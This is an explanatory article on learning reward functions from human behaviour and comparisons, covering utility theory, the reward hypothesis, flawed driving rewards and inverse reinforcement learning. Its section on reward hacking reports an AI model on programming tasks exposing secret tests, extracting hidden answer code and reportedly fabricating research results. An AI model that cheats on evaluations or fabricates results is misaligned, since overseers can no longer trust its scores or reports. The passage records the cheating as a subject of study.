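# Learning reward functions from human behaviour and comparisons instead of writing them by hand

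## What is a reward function, and what makes one cardinal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that gives a number to each step the agent takes. Most research uses standard test problems that come with a reward function, as Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a practical application, somebody has to write the reward function by hand or infer it from human data, such as demonstrations, comparisons or ratings. Methods that infer it from human data are called reward learning.

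Strictly, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means learning a reward function from behaviour. A person performs a task, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain what the person did. Learning from stated comparisons, where the person says which of two outcomes is better, is closely related, and writers often group the two. Roy calls both "reward modeling". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes IRL alongside reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a neural network on human comparisons to predict reward, then trains an agent to score well on those predictions. Both IRL and RLHF assume that the person approximately maximises a sum of rewards, and both search for the rewards that best fit the person's behaviour or comparisons.

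### States, actions and return

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the probabilities of starting in each state.

For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state is its position, its remaining charge and which patches of floor are dirty. Its actions are driving, cleaning and docking. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, driving forward usually moves the robot forward, but sometimes a wheel catches on the rug. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The reward function might give 4 for cleaning a dusty patch, 10 for cleaning up a spill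 and 0 for anything else. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and formally it assigns a probability to each action in each state.

The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards along a course of action. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The return is then r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ and so on. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot has three steps left. It can clean two dusty patches in the hall and then idle, for a return of 4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0 = 7.6. Or it can drive for two steps and clean up a spill in the kitchen, for a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The robot chooses the kitchen because its return is slightly higher. Where chance affects the outcome, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities.

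### Ordinal and cardinal scales

Suppose a person ranks three outcomes, A above B and B above C. Any three decreasing numbers can represent this ranking, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 1,000, 2 and 1. A function that assigns such numbers is a utility function, and it is ordinal if only the order of the numbers has meaning. Any increasing transformation of an ordinal utility function represents the same ranking, even if it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), any finite set of options has an ordinal utility function, provided that the person can compare every pair and the comparisons never form a cycle.

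In a cardinal utility function, the differences between values are meaningful as well as their order. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so the only transformations that preserve its information are those of the form u' = a·u + b, with a > 0. Temperature scales work the same way. Fahrenheit is 1.8 times Celsius plus 32, so if one day warms up twice as much as another in Fahrenheit, it also does in Celsius. Differences in cardinal utility measure strength of preference, or how much better one option is than another. Partially cardinal information falls between ordinal and cardinal, and includes the order of the options and some, but not all, comparisons between differences.

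Differences in utility matter when a choice involves chance. Suppose u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, which only sets the unit and zero of the scale, and an agent can either take B for certain or toss a fair coin that yields A on heads and C on tails. The toss has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, so B is better by 0.4 if u(B) = 0.9, and the toss is better by 0.4 if u(B) = 0.1. The ranking is A, B, C in both cases, so an agent that knows only the ranking can't tell which option is better, and any fixed choice is wrong in one of the two cases.

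The same example shows what each kind of transformation preserves. Applying u' = 4·u + 1 to the case where u(B) = 0.9 changes the utilities of A, B and C to 5, 4.6 and 1. The toss is then worth 3, so B is still the better choice. Raising the original utilities to the 22nd power, which is an increasing transformation for non-negative numbers, leaves A at 1 and C at 0 but lowers B from 0.9 to about 0.1. The ranking stays the same, but the toss is now the better choice because it is worth 0.5.

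Adding rewards over time raises the same difficulty, even without randomness. If the robot's reward for the spill drops from 10 to 9, the spill still ranks first, dust second and driving last. But the kitchen plan now returns 0.81 × 9 = 7.29, so the hall plan, which returns 7.6, becomes the better one. The sum compares two small rewards with one large reward, and their ranking alone doesn't determine how many small rewards make up for a large one.

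Some researchers have nevertheless built decision processes with ordinal rewards, but they have had to do so without summing the rewards. An ordinal scale has no measure of distance, so its rewards cannot be trivially aggregated, as *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) points out. The method in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tracks how often the agent can expect each grade of reward and uses this distribution in place of an expected sum. This substitute is workable, but somebody still has to choose a rule for comparing distributions, and the ranking of the grades does not always determine which distribution is better.

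### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The coin-toss example relied on the assumption that a gamble is worth the average of the utilities of its prizes. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to hold. In their theorem, these conditions are four axioms about preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities.

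Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that a person who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, also likes L at least as much as N. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which one the person prefers. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of somebody who prefers an apple to a banana. That person must also prefer a coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identical coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, however the coins are weighted. Continuity requires that if the person ranks the banana between the apple and the chocolate, some weighting of a coin that gives either an apple or chocolate makes it exactly as good as the banana.

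Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique up to transformations of the form u' = a·u + b with a > 0. The theorem therefore gives a cardinal scale, even though the axioms refer only to which lottery the person prefers, not how strongly.

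The proof constructs the utilities by setting the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. By continuity, each outcome in between has some probability p at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. This p is the outcome's utility. Independence allows each prize in a lottery to be replaced by its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, and this chance equals the lottery's expected utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. If the person finds a ¾ chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, exactly as good as Bangkok, then Bangkok has a utility of ¾.

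We can also use lotteries to compare two differences in utility. Bowling and colleagues consider four outcomes, here called W, X, Y and Z, and the claim that W beats X by as much as Y beats Z, or u(W) − u(X) = u(Y) − u(Z). Rearranging the terms and halving both sides gives ½u(W) + ½u(Z) = ½u(X) + ½u(Y), which means the person is indifferent between an even gamble on W or Z and an even gamble on X or Y. Similarly, we can use uneven gambles to express that one difference is some multiple of another.

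The scale does not measure how desirable an option is in absolute terms, and it cannot be used to compare one person's utilities with another's. Two people may have identical preferences over every lottery while one finds the best option wonderful and the other finds it barely tolerable. Adding up their utilities requires a further assumption about how their units compare.

People also break the axioms. In the paradox of the economist Maurice Allais, many prefer a sure $2,400 to a random draw from 100 lottery tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of them also prefer 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. The second choice is the first with 66 chances of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence rules out this combination of preferences. There is similar evidence against completeness. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as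 Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes an experiment on two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Asked to choose directly, 48% of 104 people took the full clean-up. Another 170 people were asked to name the figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12% of cases. The answers depended so much on how the question was asked that many of these people probably had no settled preference.

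Bowling and colleagues set such findings aside, arguing that expressing a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. That is a fair defence of a theorem about goals, but a weaker defence of reward learning, which uses human choices as evidence for the goal.

### When a goal can be written as a reward

A reward function must express a whole goal as numbers assigned to single steps. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and that rewards acquire meaning through the preferences over behaviour that they represent. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that rewards can represent all such preferences. His reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

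Bowling and colleagues determined the exact conditions under which this is true. They describe a goal as a preference over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. One policy is better than another if the person prefers the histories it tends to produce at every length from some point onwards. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the reward for a step can be defined as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on the whole history, in which case an agent with limited memory could not compute it. Standard algorithms need a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

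Representing a preference with a Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It says that putting the same step t in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in their utility by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step but not on the futures. They prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r represents it, with the utility of a history that begins with t equal to r(t) + γ(t) times the utility of the rest. The preferences therefore determine the discount factor γ(t).

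The fifth axiom excludes preferences such as wanting pasta on one evening and rice on the other, in either order. Suppose each dish has a reward on each evening. For pasta then rice to beat pasta twice, rice must earn more than pasta on the second evening. For rice then pasta to beat rice twice, pasta must earn more than rice on the second evening. No rewards satisfy both conditions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a counterexample of this form to prove that some tasks have no Markov reward in some environments. It also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a given task has one and construct it if so.

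Adding what the person ate the night before to the state solves the problem in the dinner case. The same remedy works for some attitudes to risk. For example, an agent might receive a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then choose a second reward of 0 or 1. If variance in its total reward is heavily penalised, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if the state records the first reward.

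Other goals violate the original axioms even with a larger state. A taxi company might want the shortest average journey subject to a cap on the average accident rate. It would then prefer a slow policy that respects the cap to a fast one that exceeds it. But if each policy is mixed half and half with a very safe third one, both mixtures may fall under the cap, and the company would prefer the mixture containing the fast policy. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals like this can also violate continuity. The reward hypothesis is therefore true only of a definite class of goals, and anyone who infers a reward from a person assumes that the person's goal belongs to that class.

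Within that class, the preferences determine a reward more precisely than a utility. The theorem fixes r only up to multiplication by a positive number, and adding a constant can change what the agent should do. For example, suppose we subtract 1 from the robot's original reward for every step, and the robot switches itself off after cleaning the two patches in the hall. The hall plan now returns 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 in two steps, while the kitchen plan returns −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39 in three, so the robot should switch from the kitchen to the hall. The subtraction lowers the return of longer plans more, and it cancels out only when every plan lasts equally long.

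### Noisy-rational choice

To infer a reward from people's choices, a researcher needs an assumption about how choices depend on values. The usual one is noisy-rational choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, because a single mistake would contradict perfect maximisation. Under this assumption, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β·value), where value means expected utility or expected return. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows towards infinity the probability of picking the best option approaches 1.

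In the coin toss example with u(B) = 0.9, B has a value of 0.9 and the toss has a value of 0.5. Under this rule, the person takes B about 60% of the time at β = 1 and about 98% of the time at β = 10. Only differences in value matter, because a constant added to every value cancels out. With two options, the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option is the logistic function of the difference in value.

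The rule therefore assumes a cardinal scale, and it also gives a way to measure one. If β stays at 10 and u(B) drops from 0.9 to 0.6, B is still worth more than the toss, but the person now takes it only 73% of the time. If the rule is correct, we can infer how strongly someone prefers an option from how often they choose it. Choice frequencies don't determine the scale's unit, because doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

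*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form from two conditions. Better options must be more likely to be chosen, and the ratio between the probabilities of two options must depend only on the difference between their values, regardless of the other options. With three options, the ratio of the first to the second, multiplied by the ratio of the second to the third, must equal the ratio of the first to the third. The function that turns differences into ratios must therefore turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials. The argument needs at least three options, because with two, any suitable increasing function of the difference would meet both conditions. A person's choices between pairs therefore do not by themselves single out the logistic curve.

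Pitis offers these conditions as a standard for designing agents and does not claim that people meet them. The condition on ratios fails when options are similar. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between the train and the bus and takes each half the time. If a second, identical bus is added, the rule assigns a third of the trips to each vehicle, so the train's share falls from a half to a third even though the new bus offers nothing the first did not.

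## Why is a complete numerical reward hard to write by hand?

To write a reward function by hand, a designer has to list everything that matters in the task, decide how to weigh the items against each other, and foresee the situations the agent will meet. All three are difficult in driving, for example.

### Listing what matters

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight things that a driving reward should measure: progress towards the destination, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators care about different items on this list, and their priorities vary from place to place. If the designer leaves an item out, the agent has no reason to consider it. For instance, an agent rewarded only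 for progress may accelerate and brake too harshly for the passengers' comfort.

The designer also has to define each item in numbers. This is hard even for progress, which looks like the easiest. If the reward for a step is the fraction of the route that the car covers in it, a car that always stops halfway earns as much on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels. Obedience to the law is even harder to quantify, because penalties come as fines, hours in court and time in prison, with no obvious conversion between them.

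### Setting the exchange rates

Most driving rewards are weighted sums, and the weights determine how much of one item offsets a given amount of another. In 2018, Isele and colleagues trained an agent to cross a road junction with a reward of −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. A minute of delay therefore subtracts 3 points, and a collision subtracts as much as 3 minutes and 20 seconds of delay.

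These weights also determine how much risk the agent should take. Knox and colleagues compare three outcomes, ignoring discounting. If the car waits out the 20-second time limit, it takes 100 steps and its return is −1. If it crosses successfully in four seconds, it takes 20 steps and its return is −0.2 + 1 = 0.8. If it crashes halfway across, its return is −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. With a crash probability of q, the expected return from trying to cross is 0.8 × (1 − q) − 10.1 × q, or 0.8 − 10.9q. This exceeds −1 when q is below 1.8/10.9, or about 0.165. The agent should therefore try to cross even if it crashes on nearly one attempt in six. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so this amounts to one collision for every 0.11 km of driving.

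The reward function puts the three outcomes in the right order, with success above waiting and waiting above a crash, but the gaps between them are the wrong size. This is why a designer needs a cardinal scale. Lowering the acceptable risk to one crash in a million crossings would require a penalty of about 1.8 million. A designer looking at a penalty of 10 would find it hard to tell that it is 180,000 times too small.

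One way to set the weights is to express every item in money. Knox and colleagues point out that governments already do this for some items. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure officials use to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost. Other items, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, have no established price, so someone would have to estimate what people would pay to avoid them.

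### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them in detail. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions, so they had to ask the papers' authors for most of the information. They then applied eight checks, four of which identify definite faults. A reward function is faulty if it includes unsafe hints about how to drive, ranks outcomes differently from people, tolerates too much risk, or contains a loophole that an agent can learn to exploit. Missing items, items that count the same thing twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task are only warning signs.

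To check the ranking, they estimated the returns of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. They could do this for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of these the crashing car had the higher return. For example, the reward function published with the driving simulator CARLA gives one point per metre of progress and almost no penalty for collision damage. They estimated that a car that crashes after 500 metres earns 501 points, while a parked car earns none.

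The other two reward functions, including the junction reward, ranked the outcomes correctly but tolerated too much risk. Even the strictest of the nine would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. This comparison is rough because it rests on assumed speeds and distances. Also, one of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. But different assumptions are unlikely to close such a wide gap.

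A small crash penalty is practical because an agent that begins by driving badly may learn never to move if the penalty is enormous. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Either approach keeps the goal separate from the help the agent gets in learning it.

Most of the papers mixed the two. At least 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide the agent towards behaviour the designer expects to be useful, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards among the ten papers had this guarantee. One of them penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

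### Tuning by trial and error

Eight groups of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched what it did, and adjusted the weights or items until they were satisfied. The practice is common outside driving too. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way.

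Booth and colleagues suspected that such tuning fits the reward function to one learning algorithm. They tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

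They trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, with various discount factors and learning rates. For each setting, they ranked the reward functions by the true scores of the resulting agents. The correlations between rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They also tested 107 reward functions with four different algorithms, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward function, the average total score was 232,055 for one algorithm and 107 for another. The gap shrank in 30 further runs but remained statistically significant.

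They then gave 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could. Each participant chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning they had passed over a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

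More seriously, 16 of the 30 submitted a reward function whose best policy failed at the task in some layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the reward functions worked, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. Most participants had set the four numbers by asking how good each state was in itself. One of them gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Because the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, the best policy under these numbers is to stand by the water and drink forever, receiving 0.3 at each step.

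The experiment covers only one simple task, and most participants were students. Still, the task's simplicity makes the failures more striking. All the available algorithms could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, yet 97% of participants added shaping.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the stated reward without doing what its designer wanted. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described an early and well-known case, in which an agent playing a boat-racing video game circled in one place to collect points instead of trying to win the race. Points had seemed a reasonable substitute for winning, since a player normally collects them along the way. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use the case to illustrate how two measures can agree when the designer writes the reward but differ later. Knox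 and colleagues dislike the term "reward hacking" because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

Ten years later, a leading language model did something similar on programming tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol sometimes raised its score by breaking the rules. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model cheated on tasks and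 fabricated research results.

The estimate of Sol's ability depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated. Counting them as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The prompts and the wording of the tasks may also have affected how often Sol cheated, and an evaluation of a finished model can't show which training rewards, if any, encouraged the cheating. But it does show how much a score from automatic tests can differ from the ability it is supposed to measure.

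### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers test their reward functions in the environments they have in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a written reward is good evidence of what its designer wants in those environments but poor evidence of what they want in others. Their method, inverse reward design, infers the intended reward from this evidence.

In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain only dirt, grass and targets. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. When the robot later encounters lava between itself and the target, it will drive straight through if it maximises the written reward.

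In inverse reward design, the robot first works out which routes it would take on Alice's own maps if it maximised the written reward. The average amount of each terrain along those routes forms a list of numbers called φ. Each candidate for the intended reward is a list of weights w, one for each terrain. Under that candidate, the robot's behaviour is worth w·φ, the sum of each amount multiplied by its weight.

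The method then treats Alice as a noisy-rational designer. If w is what she really wants, the probability that she writes a given reward function is proportional to exp(β·w·φ). She is therefore most likely to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour on her own maps, and β measures how reliably she does so. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β·w·φ) / Z(w)

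P(w) is the probability of the candidate before the robot considers Alice's reward function. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over all the reward functions she could have written. Dividing by Z(w) ensures that a candidate does not become more probable just by giving every behaviour a high value.

Alice's maps contain no lava, so its entry in φ is zero whatever reward she writes. Lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 all give the same w·φ and the same Z(w), so each stays as probable as it was at the start. The calculation narrows down the weights for dirt and grass but not the weight for lava.

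The robot also needs to use this uncertainty cautiously. If it maximised the average reward over the candidates, −10 and 10 would cancel out and it would still drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidates and judge each step of a route by the lowest reward that any sampled candidate gives it. If the sample includes a weight of −10, the robot drives around the lava. Comparing rewards across candidates requires a common reference point, because the zero of each candidate's scale is arbitrary. In the researchers' tests, the robot's average behaviour on the training maps worked best as the reference point.

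On simulated maps with 5% lava, robots using inverse reward design drove into lava much less often than robots that maximised the written reward. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector and had to judge the terrain from 50 raw measurements. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each patch as dirt, grass or target. Robots that maximised the written reward drove into lava more often because the classifier sometimes mistook it for a target. For robots using inverse reward design, the labels made the inference harder because they are not a linear function of the raw measurements.

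A robot this cautious will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The method is also slow, because it has to solve planning problems repeatedly, and it fails if no candidate resembles the true reward. Human designers did not write the rewards in the experiment, but the grid-world study by Booth and colleagues provides some evidence from people. Many of its participants wrote reward functions that worked only in the easier layouts, which fits the idea that a reward is most reliable in familiar conditions. However, five of the 30 participants wrote functions that failed even in the easier layouts. Participants also tended to make the same mistake of judging states one at a time, whereas inverse reward design assumes that a designer's errors are random.

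Later methods change the designer's task. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets people write a separate reward for each environment and infers a common one from them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) searches for new environments in which to test and revise the reward. In its simulations, the most useful environments often looked easy. For example, the autonomous car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other vehicles.

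### Rewards that programs check or write

Much of this difficulty disappears when a program can check the result, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. Developers can then train a language model with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. They don't have to set exchange rates, because the expected reward is just the probability of passing, and any other two numbers in the same order would lead to the same choices. Such rewards work well when passing the check is nearly the whole goal. But someone still has to decide what the tests cover, and Sol's behaviour shows that a model can sometimes pass them without solving the problem.

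When no such check exists, a language model can write the reward function. In most systems that do this, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the language model reads a description of the task, often along with the simulator's code, and drafts one or more reward functions as short programs. The system trains an agent on each draft, measures the results and has the language model revise the best one. In one run, where the task was to make a robot arm press a button, the best of eight first drafts produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Reward functions written this way typically perform far better than those written by people, according to the same paper.

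The paper compares six of these systems on four sets of simulated robot tasks. REvolve, a system from 2025, did best on three of the sets, and the differences between the other systems were mostly small. Of the 30 design choices the researchers tested, only four clearly helped. Later rounds of revision brought smaller gains, probably because most of the reward functions were weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusted the weights. These systems automate trial and error, but they still need a reliable way to judge the result.

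The benchmarks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured success with their own reference rewards, which turned out to be flawed. On walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The study was small, with only two raters, but the failures were not subtle.

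Better instructions may not be enough to get the intended reward from a language model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, asked a language model to write rewards for pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway driving. Even when they described the intended reward in great detail, the result was often no closer to it than when they gave no description. They had more success when language models only proposed what to measure, such as the share of the population in a critical condition, and an algorithm then set the weights using comparisons between imagined outcomes.

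They measured success with a score introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). In their experiments, it compared how the learned and intended rewards ranked 500 courses of action. A score based on rankings can miss errors in how far apart the rewards are. For instance, the junction reward would get a perfect score on its three outcomes even though it allows a crash on nearly one attempt in six. The comparisons also came from a simulated person or a language model, so it is not yet known how well the method would work with real people.

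## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward from behaviour?

People can often do a task even when they can't write down the right weights for it. A good driver trades off delay against risk at every junction without assigning a number to either. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the weights from how the driver behaves.

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, in the short paper *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. The researcher has to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given a record of its behaviour, its sensory inputs if they matter, and a model of its surroundings if one exists. For example, a foraging bee may weigh nectar against flying distance, wind and predators. A biologist can't fix those weights in advance, so has to infer them from the bee's behaviour.

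### Why a reward of zero always fits

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell gave the problem a mathematical form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the researcher knows the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's policy π, and assumes that π is optimal. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Then π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when

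Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a.

Each Q is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with weights that depend only on the transition probabilities, the policy and the discount factor, so the conditions are linear inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because every action then has a return of zero.

Suppose a walker can reach a village by a dry path of length 4 or a muddy path of length 2. Let L be the penalty for each unit of length and M the penalty for the mud, so the dry path's total penalty is 4L and the muddy path's is 2L + M. If the walker always takes the dry path, we can conclude only that M is at least 2L. The values L = 1 and M = 2 fit, as do L = 1 and M = 1,000, or L = 0 and M = 0.

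### The largest margin

Ng and Russell's first answer was to pick the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Their method is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that ordinary software solves quickly:

maximise Σₛ [Q(s, π(s)) − the largest Q(s, a) among the other actions] − λ·Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max. The limit R_max is necessary because doubling every reward doubles every margin. The term with λ penalises large rewards and so favours simple solutions in which most states have a reward of zero. If λ is too high, the zero reward wins again, so Ng and Russell suggested setting it just below that point.

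For the walker who always stays dry, the margin is M − 2L. With λ at 0 and both costs limited to between 0 and 1, the margin is largest when M = 1 and L = 0, which would mean that the walker doesn't mind distance. If costs can go down to −1, the programme sets L to −1, which would mean that the walker enjoys long walks. Both answers fit the behaviour, but they depend more on the limits and the preference for wide margins than on what the walker did.

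The programme also handles inconsistent behaviour poorly. Suppose the walker takes the dry path in 80% of cases and the muddy one in the rest. If both choices are optimal, the two paths must be equally good, so M = 2L. An even split would give the same answer, so the result doesn't reflect how often the walker takes each path.

### Matching features

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Ng set the more modest goal of building an agent that performs as well as the demonstrator, even if nobody learns the true reward.

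They assumed, as inverse reward design later did, that the reward is a weighted sum of the state's known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). For any policy π, the expected discounted total of each feature is

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γ·φ(s₁) + γ²·φ(s₂) + …].

The expected return of π is then w·μ(π). Suppose the agent's totals lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's totals μ_E, and the weight vector w has length at most 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

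|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The agent's return is therefore within ε of the demonstrator's for every permitted w, including the true one, so there is no need to identify the true w.

To find such an agent, the algorithm starts a list of policies with an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. When the margin falls below ε, some random mixture of the listed policies matches the demonstrator closely enough. The bound on the number of rounds grows only a little faster than the number of features.

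The walker who takes the dry path on 80% of trips covers an average length of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 and meets mud on 20% of trips. An agent that mixes the paths in the same proportions gets the same average penalty as the walker, 3.6L + 0.2M, whatever the values of L and M. But if the muddy trips were mistakes, the agent repeats them. Equal penalties are also no longer guaranteed if the walker cares about something outside the feature list, such as a dog on the muddy path.

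### Bayesian inference

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007 to keep all the candidate rewards and give each one a probability. Their method, Bayesian IRL, treats the demonstrator as noisy-rational. Let Q*(s, a; R) be the return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for R. In its usual form, the probability of R after a set of observed choices is

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ [exp(β·Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Σₐ exp(β·Q*(sᵢ, a; R))].

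Inverse reward design uses the same reasoning but treats a written reward as the evidence. P(R) is again the probability of R before seeing the evidence, and each factor in the product is the probability that a noisily rational person with reward R would make the observed choice.

Suppose a researcher starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the walker is indifferent between the paths and takes each half the time. Under the second, the walker's reward function leads them to take the dry path 80% of the time. The walker then takes the dry path on eight trips out of ten. The probability of that exact sequence of choices is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 under the first hypothesis and 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067 under the second, so the probability of the second hypothesis rises from 50% to 87%.

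A zero reward no longer fits all behaviour, because it predicts an even split. But all pairs of costs that predict 80% explain the trips equally well, so the trips never change the relative probabilities the researcher assigned to those pairs.

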